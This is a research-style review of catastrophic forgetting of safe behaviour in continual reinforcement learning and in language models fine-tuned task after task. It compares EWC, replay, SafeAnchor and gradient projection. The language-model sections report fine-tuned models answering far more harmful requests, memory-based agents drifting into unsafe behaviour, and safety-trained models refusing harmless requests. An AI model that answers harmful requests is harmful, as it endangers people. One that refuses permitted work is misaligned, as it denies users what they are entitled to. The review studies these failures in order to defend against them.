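Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of image-recognition tasks and compared elastic weight consolidation (EWC) with a penalty that resisted changes to all weights equally. The equal penalty reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. EWC reduced forgetting and still let the network learn the second task. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Without EWC, the total score across the ten games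 stayed below 1 because agents forgot each game as they learned the next. With EWC, they learned to play several games.

Later tests on control tasks were less encouraging. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to park in spaces at four different angles, one after another. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. By the end, success on the earlier angles had fallen by an average of 90 percentage points. The best EWC setting they tried reduced the fall to 76 points. The network learned all four angles when the training episodes mixed them, so its size was not the problem. A failed episode could be a crash or just a car that ran out of time, so these figures don't show how much safety was lost.

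Nolle and colleagues used online EWC, which saves memory by merging all old penalties into one. It multiplies the accumulated Fisher information by a decay factor γ at each new task. With γ at 0.9, a task keeps 35% of its original protection after ten more tasks, and with γ at 0.5 it keeps 0.1%. The protection fades at the same rate whether the task is harmless or dangerous.

EWC preserves what the old policy did, whether or not it was safe, and it preserves only behaviour that appears in the recorded sample. Coursey and colleagues took their sample from the final episode of each task. If a robot needs a recovery manoeuvre in one episode out of ten, such a sample would miss it 90% of the time, and EWC would then not protect the weights that only this manoeuvre uses. A sample of 20 episodes would miss it only 12% of the time.

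### Replaying old experience

An agent that trains on a mixture of old and new experience has to keep performing well on both. Nolle and colleagues saw this in a second parking agent, which used the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm with a replay buffer of one million steps. The agent trained on each parking angle for 500,000 steps, so the buffer kept all the data from the first angle until step 1,000,000 and had none left after step 1,500,000. The agent's success on the first angle started to fall around step 1,250,000, when about a quarter of the buffer still came from it.

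Replay suits PPO less well, because PPO learns from actions that its current policy has just taken. Old experience comes from outdated policies and can point the update in the wrong direction. One remedy is a method called CLEAR. According to *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), it trains the agent to copy its old policies on replayed data and penalises changes in its estimates of future reward.

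Each old task's share of a fixed buffer shrinks as tasks accumulate. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, the buffer keeps 20% of the episodes from one task, 10% from each of two tasks, and so on. After ten tasks, it keeps 2% from each. Suppose every task had 1,000 episodes, ten of which contained a near-accident. The buffer would hold 20 episodes per task, chosen at random, and for any given task there would be an 82% chance that none of the 20 contained a near-accident. A designer can avoid this by reserving part of the buffer for violations and near-accidents.

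### Storing a policy for each task

Keeping a frozen copy of a policy prevents what it learned from being lost. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls storing every earlier policy the simplest form of policy reuse, and MBCD, the change detector with a library of models, works this way. *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (2025) notes that training a new policy for each task improves performance but uses more memory. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also accepts separate policies as a way to avoid forgetting and focuses on training and storing them efficiently.

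Storage is hardly a problem for small controllers. A policy network with five inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs has 4,674 weights. At four bytes per weight, the network takes up about 19 kilobytes, so a thousand such policies would fit in about 19 megabytes. EWC can need more storage than saving a separate policy for each task. The version Coursey and colleagues used needs twice as much, because it saves a copy of all the weights and their Fisher information after every task.

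The harder problem is choosing the right policy. An agent that mistakes its task will run a policy that was safe under different conditions. If the task resembles an old one without matching it, the agent also has to choose which policy to start learning from. The method in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) keeps about 256 varied policies for each task. When a task begins or returns, it briefly tests a selection of them and starts from one that performs well and improves quickly. In simulated grid worlds, this recovered old skills faster than methods that preserve a single policy. The policy that scored best on its own task was often not the best starting point for another.

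Lillo and Cheney measured success and reward, but not safety cost. On a real machine, each trial could put an unsuitable policy in control, so the trials would have to run in a simulator or behind a shield.

### Two damaged robots and a coffee mug

Coursey and colleagues compared eight methods on three simulated robots, using five random seeds per method. The HalfCheetah runner went through eight stages of a million steps each: intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact. The four-legged Ant's stages followed the same order, but it lost both back legs or both front legs instead of one. Ant's speed limit was 2.6222 metres per second.

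The third robot was an arm that had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again. Each stage lasted two million steps. A coffee mug stood between the arm and its goal. The cost at each step was the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lay flat.

Three of the methods control safety: CPO, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier. PPO with EWC and PPO with replay are meant to prevent forgetting, and plain PPO does neither. The last two, Safe EWC and CF-EWC, are Coursey and colleagues' attempts to do both.

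The table shows averages over tasks and seeds for the two damaged robots. Forgetting is the reward lost between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next visit, as a fraction of the reward the agent had gained by training.

| Method | Cheetah reward | Cheetah forgetting | Cheetah cost | Ant reward | Ant forgetting | Ant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
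| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| PPO, PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| PPO + EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| PPO + replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

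Agents trained with methods that ignore the safety constraint ran fast and broke the speed limit. CPO kept to the limit much better, but on the cheetah it lost 59% of its gains between visits to a task. Forgetting was low on the ant, partly because most methods were still learning until late in the sequence, so they often did better when they returned to a task than when they left it.

Replay had the lowest forgetting on the cheetah because it learned so little, and it had few safety violations because the robot moved too slowly to break the speed limit. It ran out of memory on the other two robots. Coursey and colleagues tested only part of CLEAR, since they mixed old experience directly into PPO's updates but left out the part that copies old policies.

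The published cost figures can be used to rank the methods, but they aren't counts of violations. PPO ended with a reward of about 3,890 per episode on the intact cheetah, which means an average speed of at least 3.9 metres per second if an episode has the usual 1,000 steps. It must have broken the speed limit of 3.2 on a large share of steps. Yet its published cost there is about 20,000 per million steps, which would mean violations on only 2% of steps if the figure were a count. The totals are probably sums of averages that the software logged at intervals.

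On the arm, the table gives the success rate instead of reward.

| Method | Success | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| PPO, PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO + EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

No method was both safe and competent. The low forgetting of the three cautious methods is weak evidence that they can retain old tasks, because they had learned very little in the first place.

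An unsuitable cost limit may have contributed to this. Coursey and colleagues set it to 25 for the three safety methods, reasoning that a tilt of 25 degrees should be fine. But a CMDP limit applies to the total cost over time. A mug tilted by 25 degrees throughout a 500-step episode would accumulate a cost of 12,500 before discounting, and a mug lying flat for a single step would exceed the limit. If the software applied the limit to the episode's total, as is usual, the limit was far stricter than their reasoning implied.

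### Safe EWC

Safe EWC is PPO with EWC and a different reward:

$$r_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - 5\,C(s,a)$$

Safe EWC handles cost like a Lagrangian method with a fixed multiplier. Unlike an adjustable multiplier, it can't drop to zero during an easy task. The method also doesn't take the cost limit into account, so it applies the full penalty even when the agent is well within that limit.

The factor of 5 comes from the earlier paper *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, in which Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) divided the highest reward of PPO with EWC by its highest cost. With this factor, the cheetah gains by speeding only above about 8.2 metres per second, which is 5 above the limit. On the arm, cost is measured in degrees, so one degree of tilt carries the same penalty as a speeding violation, and the agent loses 450 points per step when the mug is lying flat.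 With a penalty this large, an agent can do best by keeping away from the mug, even if it never reaches the tap.

The results for each task on the arm support this explanation:

| Task | CPO success | CPO cost | Safe EWC success | Safe EWC cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close tap | 65% | 106,108 | 3% | 16,750 |
| Push button | 100% | 8,388 | 39% | 42,172 |
| Close drawer | 90% | 91,957 | 0% | 16,121 |

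Safe EWC had a lower cost than CPO only on the two tasks it almost never completed. On the button task, where it had some success, its cost was five times as high as CPO's. Plain PPO, which ignores safety, pushed the button every time at a cost of only 4,296. Results varied widely between seeds, but these figures provide no evidence that Safe EWC learned to complete the tasks safely.

The cheetah results are also less stable than they appear from the averages. With the front leg missing, Safe EWC had a cost of 17 and CPO had 630 in the 2025 study. In the 2026 study, which used different settings, Safe EWC had 359 and CPO had 39. The best evidence for Safe EWC comes from the ant, where its cost was well under half that of any other method and its reward was about the same as that of the three safety methods.

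It is unclear how much EWC contributed to the reduction in forgetting. On the cheetah, adding EWC to PPO left forgetting at 0.242. Forgetting fell to 0.180 only with the cost penalty as well, but Coursey and colleagues did not test PPO with the cost penalty and without EWC. The penalty alone might have reduced forgetting, since a slower gait may be easier to retain.

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison on a real robot arm in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They trained a policy in simulation to reach four targets without hitting the arm's joint limits, then let it adapt to one target at a time. They used a safe learning algorithm that, unlike Safe EWC, accounts for the cost limit. When the arm trained only for reward, it overshot the targets and hit its joint limits, with or without EWC. When it also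 trained to reduce cost, it stayed within its limits on average.

With EWC, the arm adapted more slowly but did better on the targets it was not practising. It did almost as well on these as on the current target, and this was the only variant that beat the original policy overall. But where the original policy was poor, EWC also delayed the arm in reaching safe behaviour, so stronger retention can prolong recovery after a change.

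The same method raised the success rate in a grasping task on the real arm from 20% to 60%. If each of the five seeds was tested once, as these round figures suggest, successful grasps rose from one to three.

### Why CF-EWC did not reduce cost

Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) leaves the reward unchanged and gives less protection to weights associated with unsafe actions. It multiplies each squared slope *g*² in the Fisher estimate by a factor that depends on the cost *c* of that sample:

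$$F_i^{\text{CF}} \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{g_{1,i}^2}{1 + c_1} + \frac{g_{2,i}^2}{1 + c_2} + \dots + \frac{g_{N,i}^2}{1 + c_N}\right)$$

Costs are never negative, so the factor is 1 for a safe sample and less than 1 for any other. The squared terms are never negative either. For the same policy and samples, it follows that

$$F_i^{\text{CF}} \le F_i \quad \text{for every weight } i$$

CF-EWC therefore protects no weight more than plain EWC does. It only protects some weights less, and nothing in its reward steers those weights towards safer behaviour. On the cheetah, a speeding step counts half as much as a safe one. If the robot sped throughout the sample, CF-EWC would be identical to plain EWC with λ halved.

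The results fit this analysis. CF-EWC's average cost was within 3.1% of that of PPO with EWC on all three robots. Its forgetting was slightly lower on the cheetah and the ant but higher on the arm. The published pseudocode for CF-EWC still contains Safe EWC's cost penalty, although the text says that CF-EWC omits it.

### A penalty that may have had no effect

Coursey and colleagues also tested whether the cost penalty in Safe EWC could go into the training loss instead of the reward. They added 5 times the cost to the loss and trained on the cheetah again:

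| Version | Reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | 1,631.3 ± 240.6 | 0.180 | 393.1 ± 452.4 |
| Penalty in the loss | 2,036.6 ± 555.9 | 0.242 | 6,422.6 ± 3,476.4 |
| No penalty (PPO + EWC) | 2,036.6 ± 555.9 | 0.242 | 6,422.6 ± 3,476.4 |

The last two rows match in every digit, including the standard deviations. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the cost term was too weak compared with PPO's reward terms and the EWC penalty, which grows with every task. But even a weak term would change the weights slightly at each update, and the runs would diverge over millions of steps.

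Identical figures are what one would expect if the term had no gradient at all. The recorded cost of a past step is a fixed number, so for the policy's weights θ:

$$\nabla_\theta\left(L(\theta) + 5\,C\right) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

The penalty then makes the loss larger without changing any update, so runs with the same random seeds give the same results. A copying error in the table could also explain the match. Either way, the test doesn't show that a penalty in the loss is worse than one in the reward. For the penalty to affect training, the loss must connect the cost to the probability of the actions that caused it, as Lagrangian methods do.

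### Forgetting safety and forgetting reward

The forgetting scores above measure only lost reward or success, but an agent can lose its safe behaviour while keeping its skill, or the reverse. A cheetah that forgets how to run loses reward but also stops speeding, so forgetting makes it safer. To measure lost safety directly, a designer can subtract the cost at the end of one visit to a task from the cost at the start of the next.

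Coursey and colleagues plotted the arm's safety violations around each change of task. CPO's violations rose when the task first switched from the tap to the button, and rose again when the button task returned later, although the rule about the mug never changed. They conclude that CPO forgot its safe behaviour when the reward changed. The first rise could also have come from inexperience, because the arm had never moved towards the button before, but the second is harder to explain that way. Safe EWC showed no such rise, but its arm seldom attempted the task and so had few chances to tip the mug.

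Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) measured the two kinds of forgetting separately in *SafeAdapt*. They trained agents in small grid worlds, moved the hazards and let the agents adapt. In Frozen Lake the hazards are holes in the ice, and in Poisoned Apple they are apples the agent must not collect. The table shows how the adapted agents performed on the old task, averaged over ten seeds. A critical state is one in which at least one available action is unsafe.

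| World | Method | Critical states handled safely | Safe episodes | Reward (before adapting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 0.00 (1.00) |
| | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 (1.00) |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 (1.00) |
| Poisoned Apple | Ordinary retraining | 93% | 100% | 0.91 (1.96) |
| | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 (1.96) |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 (1.96) |

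In Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt kept all of its safe behaviour but lost more than half of its reward. The other two agents had forgotten what to do in 7% of critical states, but they had no unsafe episodes because those states were not on their route. Testing the agents only by running them would have missed this forgetting. In Frozen Lake, the forgotten states were on the route, so a few wrong choices made most of the retrained agent's episodes unsafe.

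SafeAdapt keeps each weight within a set range, whereas EWC penalizes changes to the weights. It first lists every critical state of the old task and the safe actions in each. It then looks for the largest ranges around the current weights within which any combination of weights makes the policy prefer a safe action in every critical state. After each training update on the new task, it moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

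SafeAdapt checks a whole range at once by calculating the lowest total probability that the policy could give to the safe actions. If a state has *M* safe actions and this total exceeds *M*/(*M* + 1), the most probable action is safe. For example, with two safe actions, a total above 2/3 means that at least one of them has a probability above 1/3, while all the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3.

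No reward on the new task can override this guarantee. All the methods in the table learned the new task, and SafeAdapt matched the best reward in both worlds. Its performance on the new task dropped slightly in an 8-by-8 version of Frozen Lake. The guarantee covers only the old task, so the agent needs other protection while it learns the new one. The guarantee also requires a finite list of states, known unsafe actions and an agent that always takes its most probable action. A walking robot with continuous joint angles doesn't meet these conditions. With each further task, the policy would have to stay within the ranges for all earlier tasks, so the room left for learning could only shrink.

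### When an old task returns

Preparing for an old task to return can slow recovery on the current one. Yang found that old data hurts an agent after large, lasting changes but helps it when old conditions recur, and EWC has a similar trade-off. For example, if a robot's broken leg will never be repaired, protecting the gait it used when intact only makes it harder for the robot to learn to crawl.

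Storing policies separately avoids most of this conflict, because the agent can freeze a copy of its policy and then train freely on the new task. This is a better default than EWC when there are few tasks and the agent can recognise them reliably. A penalty or replay is more useful when tasks blend into one another, when the agent can't tell them apart, or when one policy has to handle several tasks within the same episode.

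Stored safety knowledge can also go out of date. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that a machine can keep performing a task well without remaining safe, and that designers should reassess old safety labels against the machine's current dynamics and sensors. For example, a robot's repaired leg may have a stronger motor, and its other legs will have worn in the meantime. A stored policy would then apply its old commands to a slightly different robot, and a speed recorded as safe might no longer be safe.

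The agent should treat a returning task as a new change point. It can start with the stored policy at reduced speed, with a backup controller ready, and compare its costs and the number of backup takeovers with the records from the last visit. If they match, it can return to normal operation. If they don't, the agent should use the stored policy only as a starting point for learning and keep the backup in place while it adapts.

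## When the learner is a language model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. Companies first train the model to predict huge amounts of ordinary text, then train it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Later, a developer may fine-tune the model by training it further on medical questions or code. Each new round of fine-tuning is a change of task.

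The developer starts each round of training, so nobody has to detect the change of task. The model usually serves no users while it trains, so unsafe answers during training hurt nobody. The danger is that the model loses safe behaviour in training and the developer releases it without noticing. The developer can't detect this loss from the training data, which contain only good answers to harmless questions. There is also no safety cost at each step, which a Lagrangian method would need to adjust its penalty.

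Developers therefore need a separate test. They send the model harmful requests, and a judge, usually another language model, counts the harmful answers. Papers often call the share of harmful answers the attack success rate, even when the requests contain no trick. A second test counts refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Searching answers for fixed phrases is a poor substitute for a judge. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that phrase searches undercount refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on the model's style.

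### Early findings on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, 31.8% of the model's answers to 330 harmful requests received the worst possible rating. Mixing in 250 safety examples reduced this to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better (22.1%), and the model remained less safe than before fine-tuning. The model also complied more readily with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with others, so an average can hide a serious loss of safety in one category.

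Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, found that models trained on safety and then on a task forgot more of their safety training than models trained in the opposite order forgot of the task. The models disproportionately forgot safety information about certain groups of people.

The strength of a model's original safety training probably has a large effect on how well its safety survives later training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already trained for safety, on school mathematics problems. Its rate of harmful answers rose only from 1.5% to 3.3%. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) started with the version without Meta's safety training and trained it on their own 10,000 safety examples. After further training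 on problems from the same mathematics collection, it answered 66% of harmful requests. The two studies used different settings and test requests, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a twentyfold gap.

### Safety after each of several tasks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on Python code, summaries of German news and science questions, in all six orders, with 5,000 examples per round. The table shows the percentage of 240 harmful requests that each model answered harmfully. Before the first round, it was 52.1% for Mistral-7B and 5.8% for Llama-3-8B.

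| Order | Mistral, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Llama, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 59.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Science, summaries, code | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| Summaries, code, science | 68.3 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| Code, science, summaries | 59.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
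| Summaries, science, code | 68.3 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| Science, code, summaries | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |

Every sequence left the model less safe than before. The first round accounted for 73% of Mistral's average increase and 63% of Llama's. Some later rounds made the model safer, though never as safe as it was at the start. On a third model, Gemma-2-9B, the rate rose only from 2.1% to an average of 8.5%.

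The models also refused fewer harmless requests. On a set of harmless requests chosen to sound dangerous, Llama refused 72.4% before fine-tuning and 12.3% afterwards. Fine-tuning had weakened refusal in general, which was an improvement for users making harmless requests.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and general science. Their safety score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests, a truthfulness score and a score for lack of social bias, so higher is better.

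| Training | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Here the loss grew over the first three rounds, from 13 points to 17 and then 18. The starting score is surprisingly high, because even with perfect marks for refusal and bias, it requires a truthfulness score of at least 74. Newer models scored between 37 and 51 on a test of the same name in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Different scoring might explain the gap, but the comparisons between methods are safer to rely on than the absolute values.

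The studies also disagree about how much task order matters. In the first table, Llama's final rate ranges from 19.6% to 52.1% across orders, while repeated runs of one order varied far less. Guo and colleagues tried all six orders of medicine, law and code, and the final score stayed between 40.5 and 44.9. Refusal makes up only a third of that score, but if the other two parts stayed constant, the refusal rate still varied by only about 13 points. Order may have mattered less because their tasks were more alike.

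Bach and colleagues used four tasks: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The rate of harmful answers rose from 2.1% at the start to an average of 36.7% over the four rounds for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 3.2% to 44.2% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Part of the increase may have come from the order of the tasks, since the researchers put general instructions first to reduce excessive refusals.

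None of these results isolates the effect of an abrupt switch, because the main experiments change the data all at once and include no gradual version for comparison. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado came closest when they split 5,000 code examples into three rounds. Harmful answers rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama without any change of task. The studies also measure safety between rounds, so they can't show whether it collapses in the first few updates or declines steadily. This matters for a model that keeps training while serving users, because people would be using it during those updates.

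### Why harmless training weakens safety

One explanation is catastrophic forgetting, since refusals and task skills share the same weights. In support of this, Alssum and colleagues found that every method they borrowed from research on forgetting reduced harmful answers. But one of these methods, EWC, cut the rate of harmful answers after mathematics training only from 66.0% to 44.8%. After code training, it cut the rate from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the coding score also fell, from 20.7% to 8.5%.

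Researchers have also looked for the lost behaviour inside the network. They compute a "refusal direction" by subtracting the network's average internal activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on mathematics substantially reduced the safety of two models, and that preserving the internal structure behind refusals limited the loss. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that, on Mistral, training on tasks alone turned the refusal direction about as far as training that included safety examples, with cosine similarities to the original of 0.74 and 0.72. The model trained on tasks alone answered 70% of harmful requests, while the one also trained on safety examples answered 1%. A developer therefore can't judge safety from this direction alone.

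A second explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first words of an answer. In the 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the model without safety training begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, because the model tended to continue the refusal. They also compared the two models' predictions for each token of harmful answers and found that these differed most in the first few tokens. If safety depends largely on the opening, new training that changes how answers begin can remove much of it.

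To test this, they limited how far fine-tuning could shift the probabilities of the first five tokens. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the results were:

| Task | Harmful answers, ordinary training | With limit | Task score, ordinary training | With limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising chats | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

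The limit prevented most of the loss but noticeably reduced performance in mathematics. Gemma-1.1-7B lost almost no safety on these tasks even without the limit, so a shallow refusal doesn't always fail. Safety training can also affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training order that, between tokens 20 and 100, suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

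Bach and colleagues propose that fine-tuning moves the model back towards its behaviour before safety training. They trained models on three selections from one harmless dataset: the examples with the largest gradients (those that change the weights most), examples near the median, and random examples. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of harmful answers rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest gradients, 12.7% with random examples and 5.8% with those near the median. Training on the largest gradients also left predictions closest to those of the pretrained model, although on Qwen the random selection brought them almost as close.

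The examples with large gradients often required a very short answer where the model would have written a long one. That might help explain why, in the first table, science questions did so much damage when they came last. But Llama lost little safety when the same questions came first, so answer format can't be the whole cause.

### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest defence is replay, which for a language model means adding old safety examples to each new round. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado built a fixed set of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests with helpful answers. They shuffled all 500 into the 5,000 examples of each round and trained on:

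$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta L_{\text{safety}} + \alpha\,\|f_\theta(x) - z\|^2$$

The middle term trains the model to give the answers in the safety set. The last term keeps *f*, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens on a safety example *x*, close to the original model's scores *z*. Setting α or β to zero removes one of these two terms. The table gives averages over three task orders, again using the harmless requests that sound dangerous.

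| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Learn safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Match original scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching the original model preserves its faults as well as its safety, so this method suits a model that was already acceptable. Learning safe answers can make a poor model much safer, but the model then refuses far too often. Suppose Mistral receives 100 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous. If the rates in the table hold, learning safe answers produces 1 harmful answer and 664 needless refusals, while matching produces about 47 harmful answers and 181 needless refusals. Compared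 with matching, learning safe answers adds about eleven needless refusals for each harmful answer it avoids.

Changing the safety set to equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples lowered Mistral's refusal rate on harmless requests by 11 to 15 points in two task orders, but raised its rate of harmful answers by 1 to 6 points. Replay hardly affected task performance. Mistral's final coding score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method.

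Alssum and colleagues also matched the scores of their safety-trained model by mixing in safety examples equal to 5% of the task data. Harmful answers after mathematics training fell from 66.0% to 0.5%, while the mathematics score fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. Guo and colleagues had much less success with simple mixing, as adding 10% safety examples raised their score after three tasks only from 43.6 to 64.8. They used a different set of safety examples, and their score also includes truthfulness and bias, which examples of refusal may do little to protect.

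### Restricting the updates

A developer can also remove the part of each update that would damage safety. One method, A-GEM, computes the gradient *g* for the task and the gradient *g*ₛ for a batch of stored safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it changes the task gradient to:

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\, g_s$$

With *g* = (2, −1) and *g*ₛ = (0, 1), the new gradient is (2, 0). The model still learns along the first direction but no longer moves against safety along the second. In tests by Alssum and colleagues, this change to the gradient reduced the rate of harmful answers after code training from 46.4% to 0.4%, with no loss in the main coding score. After mathematics training, it reduced the rate from 66.0% to 0.9%, but the mathematics score dropped by 2.2 points.

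SafeAnchor protects a set of directions instead of checking one gradient at a time. It works with LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

1. Before training, it uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in these matrices that most affect safe answers. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the measured effect.
2. During training, it removes the part of each task update that lies along those directions, with a looser restriction in layers that matter less for safety.
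3. After each round, it looks for the important directions again and merges them with the old ones.

A strict restriction in every layer raised the safety score after three tasks from 43.6 to 79.6, but lowered the average task score from 62.7 to 58.3. Loosening it in some layers brought the task score back up to 60.8 and, oddly, raised safety further, to 82.4. The full system, which also penalises changes in the model's answers to safety examples and repairs the model after a failed test, scored 85.2 for safety and 61.4 on the tasks. Guo and colleagues note that a long series of tasks could eventually use up the directions left for learning.

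Correcting the weights after training has worked less reliably. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied Safe LoRA, which adjusts later updates using the difference between a model's weights before and after its original instruction and safety training. On Llama, it reduced the rate of harmful answers from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised the rate of refusing harmless requests from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, harmful answers increased slightly at the same setting.

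Bach and colleagues restrict the data instead, keeping only the 20% of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. The table compares this method with others, using results averaged over the training rounds.

| Method | Qwen2.5: harmful answers | Qwen2.5: task score | LLaMA-3.1: harmful answers | LLaMA-3.1: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 59.1 | 44.2% | 46.5 |
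| Random selection | 31.1% | 58.9 | 31.9% | 46.8 |
| EWC | 17.4% | 59.5 | 40.2% | 46.2 |
| Separate directions for each task (O-LoRA) | 16.5% | 55.7 | 23.3% | 47.9 |
| Median gradients | 10.2% | 60.9 | 18.3% | 46.4 |

Selecting examples at random helped much less, so the benefit doesn't come only from training on fewer examples. The method needs no safety data, but it increases compute by 51%, and both models still ended up far less safe than they started.

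### Testing and returning to an earlier version

Qi and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers test every fine-tuned model and not release those that fail. When a model learns a series of tasks, the developer can save a copy before each round of training, test the new version on both harmful and harmless requests, and go back to the copy if the new version fails. Going back is easy with LoRA, because deleting the newest matrices restores the earlier model exactly.

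None of the sequential studies here measures how well going back works, but the first table suggests its main weakness. If the developer had allowed harmful answers to rise by at most four points, every first round would have failed on both models. The models would have kept their original safety but learned none of the tasks. Going back is therefore useful mainly as a backup to another defence, where the developer follows a failed round with a new attempt that uses, for example, more safety examples.

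SafeAnchor repairs a model that fails its safety test instead of discarding it. After each round, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen below 95% of its original value, it trains the model for another 200 steps on a mixture of safety and task examples, and repeats this once if necessary. One repair raised safety by about 2.7 points. Comparing with the original model is important because if each version only had to reach 95% of the previous version's refusal rate, five rounds could reduce the rate to 77% of its original value while every version passed the test.

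### Agents that learn through notes

Some agents built on language models never change their weights. They save notes about past work and read the relevant ones before acting, so a new note can change their behaviour immediately. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that such agents can become less safe as their memory grows. In one set of tests, all the models behaved safely without memory, but they sometimes behaved unsafely when they had it. In a customer-service setting, particular incidents in the agent's experience could trigger an abrupt decline in safety.

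*MemEvoBench* (2026) tested agents with a memory made to resemble one that had gone wrong over time. Without this memory, the agents gave unsafe answers substantially less often. The risk persisted in a more realistic memory system.

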